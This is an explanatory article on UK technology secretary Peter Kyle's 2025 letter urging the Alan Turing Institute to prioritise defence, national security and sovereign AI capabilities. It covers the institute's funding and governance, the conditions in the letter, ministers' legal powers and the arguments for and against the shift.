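# Peter Kyle's 2025 letter asking the Alan Turing Institute to focus on defence and national security

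## The institute and its funders before July 2025

The Alan Turing Institute is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. It is named after the mathematician and codebreaker Alan Turing, is based in the British Library in London, and works with universities, companies and public bodies. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the cabinet minister for science and technology, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, asking it to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first. A country has sovereign capability in AI when it can build, run and control important systems without depending on foreign suppliers. At the time, the institute was an independent charity that got most of its money from public sources, and it was already well into cutting its own programme.

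### A charity that runs on public money

David Cameron's government set up the institute in 2015 as a national institute for data science, on the advice of the Council for Science and Technology. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, founded it as a joint venture with five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London), and each partner gave a five-year grant. The institute added AI to its remit in 2017 on a government recommendation, according to the short history in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). A looser network around the institute had grown to 65 universities by spring 2024.

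The institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, with members instead of shareholders. Its charitable object is "the furtherance of education for the public benefit" in the data sciences. The trustees set its strategy and approve its budget. The institute's accounts for the year to March 2024 describe the rules for choosing trustees, which were rewritten in February 2024 (Alan Turing Institute, 2024). Each founding member may shortlist candidates for one seat, but the board makes the appointment, and there must be at least as many trustees from outside the founding bodies as founders' nominees. The board elects its chair by a supermajority and can remove the chair by a simple majority. Ministers have no role in these decisions, so a technology secretary could ask the institute for new priorities or new leaders but had no power under these rules to impose either.

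On 19 May 2025, weeks before the letter, the science minister Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that the institute was independent and that its reorganisation was "being handled internally", according to Hansard's *Science and Innovation* (2025). Lord Patel, a crossbench peer, then asked what oversight the department had. Vallance replied that the state's financial contribution brought with it "a clear responsibility for government to ensure that this is run well".

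That money reached the institute in stages. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Kyle led, funded UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. EPSRC is one of UKRI's research councils, and EPSRC paid the institute. (DSIT no longer exists. Andy Burnham's government disbanded it in July 2026 and moved UKRI to a new business and science department, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.)

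The largest single commitment was a five-year core grant of £100 million, which the Chancellor announced in 2024 and EPSRC was to deliver, according to UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*. Vallance put it at £20 million a year from 2024 to 2029, more than in the previous period. EPSRC had awarded £10 million towards core operating costs for 2023-24. Core funding pays for rent, computing, lawyers, accountants, personnel staff and executives, which project funders seldom cover. Losing it therefore puts a whole research organisation in doubt, whereas other projects can continue after the loss of a project grant.

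In the year to March 2024 the institute had an income of £45 million. Research councils supplied £20.4 million, nearly all of it from EPSRC, and research partners supplied £11.4 million. Another £10.3 million came through Turing Innovations Limited, a trading subsidiary that holds the institute's commercial partnership in defence and security. The state therefore bought work from the institute as well as funding it. The figures below, in millions of pounds, come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, a page of the official register of charities in England and Wales. The last column shows government grants and contracts as a share of income.

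| Year to 31 March | Income | Spending | Government grants | Government contracts | Government share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 2.9 | 59% |
| 2022 | 51.1 | 39.3 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 2023 | 52.5 | 47.3 | 32.1 | 5.6 | 72% |
| 2024 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 21.9 | 9.0 | 69% |
| 2025 | 49.0 | 58.1 | 24.2 | 12.9 | 76% |

Contract income more than quadrupled in four years, while grants rose and then fell back. Spending exceeded income in the last two years. Much of the gap in 2023-24 was planned, because the institute was spending grants it had received earlier, but it could not do this indefinitely.

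Defence was already an established part of the institute's work. Its partners included the Ministry of Defence and the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (DSTL), the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the domestic security service MI5. In 2022 the institute opened the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which studies how new technologies affect national security.

### What the 2024 review found

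EPSRC attached conditions to the core grant based on a review that an independent panel carried out between May and December 2023. Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel, and two of its six other members worked at DSTL. EPSRC didn't publish the findings until April 2024, but Vallance and others call it the 2023 review.

The panel found "strong evidence" of high-quality and influential work, praised the institute's software engineers, and picked out several projects that a single university would have struggled to run. One was Project Bluebird, an attempt with the air traffic control company NATS to have an AI system manage a section of airspace in live trials. Another was the security centre, which the panel credited with bringing researchers and policymakers together. Companies and foreign researchers valued the institute as a single point of access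 to British universities. Some government departments trusted its advice, but others found it too slow to be useful.

The panel criticised the institute's governance most harshly. Under the founding agreement, the board took part in operational decisions and every member held a veto, which made change slow and difficult. The founding universities kept this power even though they had stopped providing core funding. Academics elsewhere felt shut out, and several told the panel that the institute competed with them for grants when it should have been bringing them together. The panel concluded that the structure had to "change fundamentally" if the institute was to act for the whole country.

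The panel objected to a governance arrangement that suited a consortium of universities but not a national body. This was a less sweeping verdict than the title of Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024) suggests. According to the same article, Tony Blair and William Hague had proposed winding down the institute's functions. UKRI's auditors examined governance separately and gave it "moderate" assurance, finding a good system with room for improvement. In a second audit, of the accounts, they gave only "limited" assurance because the institute could not show that the staff time it charged to UKRI projects matched the hours people had worked. The panel also found it hard to tell from the documents how the institute had spent its core funding.

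It recommended five more years of support, at no less than £15 million a year, on four conditions:

- a new governance structure, in place by the end of 2024;
- a clearer account of the institute's strategy and what it would produce;
- a plan for carrying the strategy out, including which existing activities would stop;
- a financial plan for the next five years.

The institute rewrote its constitution in February 2024, acting on the first recommendation before the review was public. UKRI said in *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* that it was working with the institute to ensure the recommendations were implemented.

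The panel also held that a national institute should be "independent and impartial". It asked the funders and the government to state clearly what they wanted from the institute, especially whether advising government should be one of its main jobs. This position allowed ministers to give direction, within limits. The panel endorsed defence as one of three areas of work without ranking it above the other two, and briefly warned that defence partnerships could be in tension with responsible innovation.

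### Turing 2.0 and the cuts already under way

Those three areas came from the institute's own strategy, *Turing 2.0*, published in March 2023. The institute had taken on several hundred projects across many fields in its first years. The new strategy organised its research around health, the environment, and defence and national security, with basic research in support. By May 2025 Vallance was counting "fundamental AI" as a fourth theme. The strategy also presented the institute as a source of independent advice, free of commercial incentives.

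The panel liked the tighter focus but could not find out which of the older activities would end, and its third condition required an answer. Jean Innes, chief executive since July 2023, took on the job of providing one. In March 2025 she told the *Financial Times* that the institute needed "a much more focused agenda on a small number of problems". In April the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that 22 of 104 projects would go forward. Both statements, made months before the letter, appear in the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025).

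Other counts of the same review differ. Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*, an extract from a press report that quotes the same words from Innes, says the institute was closing or offloading almost a quarter of 101 projects. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords in May that at least 21 were shutting. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), Innes wrote that the institute had reviewed over 100 projects and decided to "close, spin out or complete" 78 of them. Most likely, the low figures cover projects the institute ended early or handed to others, while the high ones also include projects that finished as planned. Either way, the institute had chosen to shed most of its portfolio before Kyle wrote, and Innes attributed this to the board's new direction and EPSRC's funding conditions.

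The job cuts are harder to date. The press report that Slashdot extracted on 1 April 2025 said the institute was considering them. On 12 August, after the letter, Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) cited *Guardian* reports that the institute had "recently" told around 50 of its more than 400 employees that they were at risk of redundancy. The institute was therefore considering cuts before the letter, but it may have issued some of the formal notices afterwards.

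At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter expressing a lack of confidence in the leadership. Clement-Jones told the Lords that the signatories had written of a "catastrophic decline in trust" and claimed that the institute's viability was in question. He added that three of the four directors of science and innovation had resigned, along with the chief technology officer, who had joined in October 2024 and left on 9 May 2025. Vallance did not dispute the account and attributed "a lot of current upheaval" to the size of the change. The staff letter was about how the institute's leaders were running the reorganisation, and it came more than six months before any minister publicly asked for defence to take priority.

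### Why defence was on ministers' minds

Kyle had already moved another AI body in the same direction. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, he announced that the AI Safety Institute, a separate government organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of his department would deal with bias and freedom of speech. He also wrote that he had "instructed" the AI Security Institute to take a leading role in testing models, which he could do because it was part of government, but he could not properly instruct a charity such as the Alan Turing Institute.

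The Strategic Defence Review, a government review of the armed forces published in June 2025, made "a shift towards greater use of autonomy and artificial intelligence" an immediate priority. The review predicted that AI would bring greater accuracy and lethality at lower cost, and that the conventional forces could be using uncrewed and autonomous systems within the next five years. It suggested, for example, that the Royal Navy might use AI to pick out the sound of Russian submarines.

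Later that month the prime minister, Keir Starmer, committed the country to a new NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5% must go on core defence, and up to 1.5% may go on security-related investment, a looser category. This gave the government a possible budgetary reason to care how it classified its research spending. After Kyle's letter, reporters asked whether public funding for the institute would count towards the target. Downing Street said that the 1.5% would include "investments that raise the overall resilience of our society", but did not say whether that covered the institute's funding.

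## What the letter asked for and how it used funding

Kyle probably wrote to Gurr between 1 and 4 July 2025, because ministers later told Parliament that he had written "in July" and the BBC ran its own story about the letter on 4 July. Politico reported the letter first, according to Sofia Villegas's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (2025), an article in the Scottish magazine *Holyrood*. The full text does not appear to be public. Reporters quoted some passages and paraphrased others, so the main demands are clear but any qualifications may be missing.

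### The demands

Kyle's main demand was that the institute "reform itself further to prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". He called stronger British AI "critical" to national security and, in the BBC's paraphrase, wanted it at the core of the institute's activities. These passages alone would not have ruled out research on health or the environment, because the institute could still do other work alongside its core activities.

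Kyle also wrote that the institute's existing work outside defence would have to be "reoriented" to serve the new priorities and to strengthen the country's sovereign AI capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. Some commentators took this as an order to close programmes. UnHerd (2025), a British opinion site, said Kyle had instructed the institute to "shutter the vast majority of its research programs". The published extracts of the letter contain no such instruction, and the institute had decided to drop most of its projects months earlier.

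How much of the institute's existing work could continue under the new focus depended largely on the meaning of "sovereign", the loosest of Kyle's three priorities. The institute was working on weather prediction, and a forecasting system that Britain builds and runs for itself is arguably a sovereign capability. Its published study of how many children use AI to study and play would be much harder to fit under any of the three priorities.

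According to Computer Weekly, Kyle also wanted research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do, tangible results for "government missions", collaboration between disciplines, and a single coherent programme serving the government's defence and security aims. Much of this resembled the 2024 review, whose panel had asked for a clearer plan and a more national role. The mention of missions also left some room for other subjects. On 3 September Vallance told the Lords that the missions important to the government included climate and healthcare as well as defence, according to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes debates and written answers.

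Kyle wanted an executive team with "a relevant background and sector knowledge to lead this transition". Because the transition was towards defence, he was in effect asking for executives who knew defence or security. The quoted words don't apply to Gurr's board of trustees. They would have given Innes, the chief executive, little reason to think Kyle had confidence in her. They don't name anyone or explicitly call for a resignation, but Villegas and the BBC both understood Kyle to want major changes in leadership.

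Kyle offered closer ties with the security services in return. The government would increase the number of defence and national security staff "embedded within the ATI" and give them and the institute's researchers new research problems to work on. When the institute replied in August, it promised stronger relationships with the defence and security communities "at executive and board level", according to the technology news site The Stack.

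### The funding terms

Five financial terms appear in the extracts that the BBC, Villegas and Civil Society published:

- The institute should go on getting the money it needed to carry out its reforms and Turing 2.0.
- The government might review the institute's "longer-term funding arrangement" in 2026.
- Further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" that Kyle had set out.
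- The government would hold its research funding "from national security and defence" at the current level for three years.
- The reforms "should lead to reduced dependency" on government funding from 2026-27 onwards.

These terms are hard to reconcile. Kyle promised money for Turing 2.0, a strategy covering health, the environment, and defence and national security, but made later funding depend on a vision that ranked defence and national security above the other two. The institute could therefore have carried out Turing 2.0 exactly as its board had written it, as the first term required, and still have failed to meet the condition for later funding.

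Kyle wanted more defence work but promised only the same amount of defence funding, and the quoted words do not mention any adjustment for inflation. Money for any growth would therefore have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the core grant and from what the institute had been spending on other subjects. In August a spokesperson told The Stack that the institute would close, complete or spin out projects that did not match the new focus and "reinvest in our new priority areas".

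"Reduced dependency" could mean smaller government grants, or the same grants alongside more income from companies and philanthropists. The extracts give no target. According to the Charity Commission, the institute received £37.1 million in government grants and contracts in 2024-25 and £11.9 million from all other sources. If government funding had stayed level, the institute would have had to raise its other income by more than half, to about £18.6 million, to bring the government's share down from 76% to two-thirds. A turn towards defence probably makes other income harder to raise, because governments are the main buyers of defence research.

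The core grant gave the government its greatest leverage. It was worth £100 million over five years, an average of £20 million a year. That is about 44% of the institute's £45 million income in the year to March 2024, though this is only a rough guide because that income predates the new grant. It is about 41% of the £49 million income in 2024-25. Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push* gave the £100 million as an annual sum, which would be more than twice the institute's entire income.

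A review in 2026 could not have put the whole £100 million at risk either. If the funding was spread evenly, the institute would have received £40 million by the end of March 2026, with £60 million left for the next three years. Losing the rest of its core funding might still have closed the institute. UKRI did carry out a midterm review, which it described in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* as a test of the institute's focus, performance and strategic contribution. These criteria were close to Kyle's concerns, but the extracts do not show that he meant this review.

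### Threat or proposal

Staff and much of the press took the terms as a threat. In August 2025 anonymous employees complained to the Charity Commission that the £100 million was "now at risk of being withdrawn" and that losing it could cause the institute to collapse. They also blamed the letter for "a crisis in governance". The BBC quoted the complaint in *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* and stated as fact that Kyle had "threatened to withdraw" the funding. Later that week, it reported in *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* that Kyle had "instructed" the institute to prioritise defence and threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not. Technology Magazine called the letter an "ultimatum".

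Other reports were more careful. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) presented the threat as a claim made by employees. The Guardian's *UK’s Leading AI Research Institute Told to Make ‘Significant’ Changes* (2026) reported only that the government had expected an overhaul and had said funding could be reviewed. The BBC's own first story, which quoted the letter at some length, reported that *further* investment would depend on the institute delivering what Kyle wanted, and mentioned no threat to withdraw the grant.

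A DSIT spokesperson told the BBC in August that Kyle wanted the institute to deliver "real value for money for taxpayers". The spokesperson added that the institute was independent and already consulting on how to refocus under Turing 2.0, and that Kyle's changes "would do exactly that". This obscured a difference between the two plans, since Turing 2.0 did not put defence first.

In Parliament, ministers consistently called the letter a proposal. Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, said on 10 July that Kyle had "proposed a shift in its remit", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Clark added that the institute was independent and that "this realignment process is being handled internally". Vallance had used the same phrase in the Lords on 19 May, as Hansard records, but he was referring to the institute's own move to Turing 2.0.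 Within a week of the first reports, DSIT was applying the phrase to a change a minister had asked for.

A peer or MP then asked how the government assessed the institute's progress against the terms of its £100 million agreement, including its delivery plans and performance indicators. Vallance's reply of 18 September, in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), gave no indicators. He wrote that the institute had made progress but needed to take "further steps" away from a broad portfolio, and that Kyle had been "proposing a set of changes". He added that the government was working with UKRI and the institute to deliver the secretary of state's vision. The institute had already accepted the new priorities, so this reference to delivery does not prove that it had never been free to refuse them. Kyle had left DSIT by September, but the department still treated his letter as its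 policy.

Baroness Lloyd used almost the same words about a proposal when she answered for the government on 12 November. She was asked how ministers would stop a new cyber-defence programme from taking money from the institute's other AI research. According to Parallel Parliament, she replied that health and the environment remained two of the institute's three "grand challenges", but gave no assurance about their funding.

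Employees facing redundancy wanted new leaders, so they had reason to stress the danger. Gurr told the BBC in October that the institute was responding to a request at a time of need, according to *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*. He also had reason to describe the letter as he did, because he needed the government's money and goodwill.

The letter's published wording supports a narrower charge than the one staff made. Kyle does not say there that the government will take back the £100 million, and he says at one point that funding should continue. But he made later investment conditional and raised the prospect of an early review, and the institute got about three-quarters of its income from government. It was reasonable for the institute to read this as a threat to its future funding. Calling the letter a "proposal" describes Kyle's legal position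 accurately but leaves out most of the pressure on the institute.

The institute's money had come with conditions before. Those in the 2024 review came from an independent panel and dealt mainly with how the institute was governed and planned its work. Kyle was a minister, and his conditions concerned what the institute should study and what sort of people should run it.

### What a minister could order

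Kyle could not order the institute to do any of this. Its trustees set the strategy and are responsible for the charity, and they would have had to decide that focusing on defence served its educational purpose. Kyle acknowledged in the letter that the institute was "an independent organisation", but argued that its reliance on public funding made it "imperative" to get the most from the money.

Ministers relied on the institute's independence when answering difficult questions. In September 2025 members of Parliament asked about claims that universities were threatening to sue over cancelled partnerships, and about the possible closure of the institute's public policy programme. Vallance replied to both that the institute was handling its consultations internally, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) and a second answer on the site. Asked about staff complaints,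 he said the institute was responsible for dealing with them. The government was thus helping to choose the institute's direction while leaving the institute to answer for the consequences.

The minister's legal powers were over UKRI, rather than directly over the institute. Under section 101 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, the secretary of state may give UKRI grants on whatever terms the minister considers appropriate, subject to some limits, and may earmark money for a particular research council such as EPSRC. Section 102 lets the secretary of state direct UKRI on how it allocates or spends those grants, and UKRI must comply. A minister who wanted to cut the institute's core grant could therefore have tried to do so through UKRI. Whether UKRI could have stopped the payments early would have depended on its agreement with the institute. In their answers about the letter,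 ministers spoke of working with UKRI and did not mention directing it.

Section 103 restrains these powers loosely. The minister "must have regard to" the Haldane principle when making a grant to UKRI, setting the grant's terms or giving a direction that concerns the research councils. The Act defines this as the principle that "decisions on individual research proposals" are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) also describes it as a rule about project funding, which UKRI applies through independent, expert-led assessment. The duty to have regard to the principle obliges a minister to consider it but does not forbid departing from it.

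On that wording, the principle hardly applied to Kyle's letter. The letter was addressed to a charity, so it was neither a grant to UKRI nor a direction to it. It also asked the institute to change its broad purpose, whereas the statutory principle concerns the choice between individual proposals. The principle would have mattered more if Kyle had then told UKRI which of the institute's projects to fund.

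The same Act sets a stricter rule for money that goes through Research England, the part of UKRI that funds English universities. Ministers may not frame their terms or directions for that money by reference to particular "programmes of research". Sections 101 to 103 contain no equivalent ban for EPSRC.

Nobody appears to have invoked the Haldane principle against the letter, either in Parliament or in the press, but a dispute about the principle broke out that autumn over UKRI's budget as a whole. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor at DSIT, announced on 24 November that £8 billion of UKRI's £38.6 billion budget would go to national priorities, including defence, health and net zero research. Critics complained of political interference. Kendall replied that people had "somewhat mischaracterised" the principle as a complete separation of public research from public policy, according to Times Higher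 Education's *Kendall: Haldane not breached by research spending direction* (2025). The article does not mention the institute.

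## Who supported the change, who opposed it, and why

People disagreed about whether the institute should scale back its other work in favour of defence, and whether changing its research focus could fix an organisation that many on both sides thought was failing. Hardly anyone who argued in public about Kyle's letter wanted the institute to give up defence research. Some of the institute's harshest critics thought the defence team was its best part, and Lord Clement-Jones, who opposed the new direction, said a defence focus was not "inherently problematic".

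### The case for putting defence first

DSIT told the BBC in August 2025 that Kyle's changes would give the institute a key role in national security and put it "where the British public expects it to be". DSIT gave no evidence of what the public expected. Innes and Gurr wrote in their reply to Kyle that month, reported by Times Higher Education, that a national institute had a duty to help protect the country "at this time of national need". They also adopted Kyle's test for the institute's work, which was that it should do research that companies or individual universities could not or would not do.

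Louis Mosley, who runs the British arm of the American software company Palantir, supported the change. He told the BBC that Britain was in "an AI arms race against our adversaries" and should put all its resources into staying ahead, because that was the best way to preserve peace. Palantir has supplied data software to the British armed forces and would probably gain business from more military spending on AI. Mosley also joined the Ministry of Defence's Industrial Joint Council in May 2025, according to a speaker biography from the Hoover Institution. There is some tension between his support and Kyle's wish for sovereign capability, because Palantir is a foreign supplier.

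Mosley argues for more defence AI but doesn't explain why this institute should supply it. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) gives a reason. The blogger Alec Muffett posted the essay in May, two months before the letter, but it contains a correction dated 2 April, so it must have appeared elsewhere first. Its author is probably Alex Chalmers, who later wrote about the institute for UnHerd, so the two pieces may not be independent evidence. The author spoke to current and former staff, academics, funders and civil servants, most of whom the essay doesn't name.

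According to the essay, a public body has obvious advantages in working with the security services, whereas think tanks can write about AI ethics, and health research belongs in universities with hospitals. The institute had also forecast flight demand with British Airways and improved Android game recommendations for Samsung, which was work that companies could have bought from academics or consultants.

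*How to reform a National AI Institute?*, an unsigned July 2025 blog post by someone who had worked on the institute's projects, notes that banks and drug companies kept coming back, each paying about £1 million a year, so they presumably liked what they got. That shows the work was useful, but not that a national institute had to do it.

The Aardvark Weather forecasting system is a better example. It makes forecasts tens of times faster than existing systems and uses thousands of times less computing power, according to BusinessCloud, a business news site. Cambridge researchers led its development with the institute's support, but it is hard to tell how much they depended on the institute.

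The economic argument for public research applies to medicine and climate research as much as to defence. Ben Johnson (2025), a professor of research policy and former government adviser who welcomed Kyle's letter, has explained that companies invest too little in research because much of the benefit goes to other people. He put the benefit to society at up to four times the company's own return, or more.

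Supporters also had to explain how more research would reach the armed forces. Chalmers, in UnHerd, cited a parliamentary committee that had found few examples of defence AI getting beyond small experiments. Johnson had written in April 2025 that promising defence technologies stalled because of inertia and slow procurement. If they are right, the armed forces' main difficulty is adopting new technology, which a larger research programme would not solve. Kyle's offer to embed more defence staff at the institute partly addressed this, because researchers would work beside people who might use the results.

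### Critics who thought a new focus would not be enough

Two years before the letter, the former party leaders Tony Blair and William Hague wrote in *A New National Purpose* (2023) that the institute had "demonstrably not" kept Britain at the cutting edge of AI. They thought money alone did not explain this, because the Canadian institute Mila and the open-source group EleutherAI had achieved a lot on fairly small budgets. They proposed winding down the institute's AI work and leaving it to concentrate on digital twins, computer replicas of physical things such as a patient's heart. The money would go to Sentinel, a proposed national laboratory for testing and controlling advanced AI.

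Times Higher Education left out the word "AI" when it quoted Blair and Hague's proposal, which made it sound like a plan to close the whole institute. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to have a wider remit and much more money than the institute, so their remedy was very different from Kyle's.

Their most specific complaint was that British institutions had missed large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They found little or no mention of such models in the latest AI strategies of the institute, the University of Cambridge and the government. *How not to build an AI Institute* gives more detail:

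- The institute's output did not mention language models at all until early 2023.
- Its Turing 2.0 strategy, published that March, refers to them once in 66 pages.
- The only talk on generative AI at its 2023 conference came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic.
- Only one of the 25 people on its three advisory boards worked for a company at the forefront of AI.

The claim about the institute's entire output is sweeping, since the institute had taken on several hundred projects. The strategy is better evidence because the institute's leaders published it a few months after ChatGPT made language models famous.

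Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who directed the institute's research on foundational AI from 2022 to 2024, answered in 2023 that "hindsight is a wonderful thing". Other senior researchers said language models had surprised the whole world. The essay's author replied that national newspapers had covered OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and that a widely read annual report on AI had discussed language models the same year.

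Adrian Smith, then the institute's director, told Times Higher Education that Blair and Hague had not consulted widely and that their comments were "ill-informed". He saw the institute's job as applying AI to national problems and being the government's trusted adviser on the technology.

Smith was right that it was unreasonable to expect the institute to lead the world in building models. Training a single leading model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Blair and Hague, and the institute's whole income in 2022-23 was £52.5 million. But a trusted adviser on AI should have warned ministers that language models were coming, and Smith's reply doesn't show that the institute had done so. The same criticism applies to Cambridge and to the government's own advisers, which suggests a wider weakness in British AI research, but none of this evidence indicates that a focus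 on defence would fix it.

The essay blamed the universities' control of the institute. Academics who led its programmes kept their university jobs and often worked there no more than a couple of days a week. One former employee described the institute as "a set of sole traders" and said some academics treated it as "a fancy coffee room".

In 2019 the five founding universities paid in £5 million and got £9.8 million back in grants, while newer partners paid £8 million and got less than £4 million. These figures suggest that the founders got an unusually large share, which would help explain why other universities felt shut out. They don't show that the founders profited, as the essay describes it, because grants go towards the cost of research, and the essay itself notes that research councils usually cover only about 80% of a project's full cost.

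The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, published its own plan on 21 July 2025, less than three weeks after news of the letter broke. Johnson was one of its two authors. According to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank*, they wanted to dismantle the institute and rebuild it under a new chief executive with defence experience and an entirely new board, with priority for leaders from AI, defence and start-ups. Johnson added in a series of posts that the change would take 36 months, with clear phases and performance indicators.

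According to BusinessCloud, the plan argued that funders and university partners shared control in a way that blurred responsibility, and that some projects duplicated work elsewhere. UKTN reported that the plan also said the institute had ignored defence. In his own summary, however, Johnson called the defence work the "standout exception" to a record of drift. He supported Kyle's choice of subject but thought success would depend on new leaders and a new structure, and warned that it was not guaranteed. The institute told UKTN that it was already shaping a "new phase" and would "double down" on defence, but did not address the proposal to replace its board.

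Chalmers was even more pessimistic. He wrote in UnHerd on 14 August that there was a case for a well-funded defence technology institute working on drones, sensors and electronic warfare, but that Kyle had little chance of getting one. Ministers did not choose the institute's leaders, the universities were unlikely to give up academic programmes for security work, and Innes and Gurr had told staff they had no plans to change focus. Chalmers predicted that the institute would ignore the letter, but the next day it published its promise to "step up" defence work.

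### Opponents of a narrower institute

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, argued that an institute devoted to defence would no longer be a national AI institute. She was on the leadership team of Responsible AI, a £31 million public programme that funds the kind of work Kyle's priorities would have displaced.

Harin Sellahewa, professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, said in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) that the change could "exclude many researchers and academics" and that people might stop seeing the institute as the national one. Gurr had already said that defence should not be the "sole focus" and that some health and environmental work would continue, as the BBC reported. Sellahewa took this into account but doubted that "selected projects" in those fields would be enough for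 the institute to make a lasting difference to society.

*How to reform a National AI Institute?* argued that the security rules accompanying a defence focus would bar most of the existing staff, because Britain cannot find enough AI experts among its own citizens. Many of those who could stay would leave for companies that pay three or four times as much. Visiting doctoral students would lose their places, and some organisations could not legally share data with researchers who were unable to explain how they would use it. The paper predicted that the institute would become "another defense lab", possibly a good one, but that nobody would be able to see its work.

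How far these predictions come true depends on how much of the work is secret. The institute's defence programme already had its own team, and its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security publishes research openly. The institute could probably expand both without requiring all its other staff to pass a security check. The risk would grow if it moved most of its general researchers onto classified projects.

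Some opponents wanted the government to set up a separate defence body. Christian de Vartavan, an associate of the parliamentary group on AI, argued in the Lib Dem Voice article *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D* that defence work needs secure facilities, cleared staff and specialist oversight, which a converted civilian institute could not easily provide. But his list of existing defence AI bodies includes a research centre that the institute runs with the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies. *How not to build an AI Institute* makes a similar proposal, but because it sees little value in the institute's other work. It suggests saving the security centre, perhaps as a sister organisation to the AI Security Institute.

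Clement-Jones was most concerned about independent advice. On 19 May 2025, before the letter, he asked in the Lords whether the institute would keep its leading role in advising on AI ethics, regulation and standards. In reply, Vallance listed the institute's four research themes and did not mention ethics, as Hansard shows.

In September Clement-Jones told Times Higher Education (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025) that the country needed "dispassionate advice" on using AI ethically. He said making defence "virtually the exclusive domain" was "a perversion" of the institute's original mission, though this overstates what the institute had announced. He also said the government was using defence as "cover for broader institutional failure", meaning that a new focus would let it avoid dealing with bad management.

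Critics disagreed about whether the ethics and policy work was worth saving. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who had both left in July, had run what the BBC described as a successful programme that helped public bodies use AI. *How not to build an AI Institute* quoted a member of staff who said the public policy programmes produced some of the "wooliest outputs imaginable". The essay also criticised the institute for restating familiar problems such as bias instead of building tools to fix them. By contrast, the Vector Institute in Toronto had released free software that finds and corrects bias in training data. These criticisms are about how well the institute did the work, so they don't address Clement-Jones's point that somebody independent should do it.

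An employee who had consulted colleagues told Times Higher Education that a single focus was "too narrow", because AI was useful for many national priorities and a national institute should work on that scale. Chalmers dismissed the staff protests as coming from people whose projects the institute had cut. Some of them did have jobs to protect, but that doesn't affect whether their argument is right.

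### Few universities spoke in public

The public criticism from academia came from individuals, including Hall and Sellahewa, who spoke for themselves and not for their universities. UnHerd reported that academics were calling the letter an attack on their freedom but did not name any. None of the five founding universities appears to have published a statement for or against the change. They may have preferred to influence the institute through its board, which included senior figures from partner universities, among them Anne Trefethen of Oxford and Jane Hillston of Edinburgh.

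In August 2025, the Institute of Science and Technology, a professional body that supports people working in AI, said it was "disappointed and concerned" by the apparent disarray and called for more coordination across the sector. It took no position on defence.

The strongest sign of anger among universities is a parliamentary question of 1 September 2025, in which a peer asked the government for its view of claims that universities were threatening legal action over cancelled partnerships. In his answer of 19 September, recorded on Parallel Parliament, Vallance neither confirmed nor denied the claims and left the matter to the institute.

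Neither the question nor the answer names a university, a partnership or a legal ground for suing, and no university seems to have confirmed a threat publicly. Vallance linked the consultation on cutting projects to Turing 2.0, which the institute had adopted two years before the letter. Any threats may therefore have been about the earlier cuts rather than defence.

### The points in dispute

The argument about breadth is partly about where useful research comes from. *How to reform a National AI Institute?* noted that the web was invented at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and that the BBC's request for a cheap computer led to the chip designer ARM. It concluded that nobody can predict where good ideas will come from. But CERN works in a single scientific field and the BBC wanted one product, so these examples show that focused work can have unexpected benefits too.

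A better argument for breadth is that working in several fields let the institute's engineers carry tools and methods from one to another. The institute had already given up its widest ambitions with Turing 2.0, and by July 2025 the choice was between treating a few priorities equally and putting one ahead of the rest.

The critics' praise for the defence team suggests that the institute's problems came more from its management than from the subjects it studied. *How not to build an AI Institute* attributes the team's success to its independence, its clear sense of mission and its close ties to industry and the intelligence agencies. The institute could have organised health research in much the same way, with hospitals in place of the agencies. Moving researchers into defence would not automatically give them any of these advantages.

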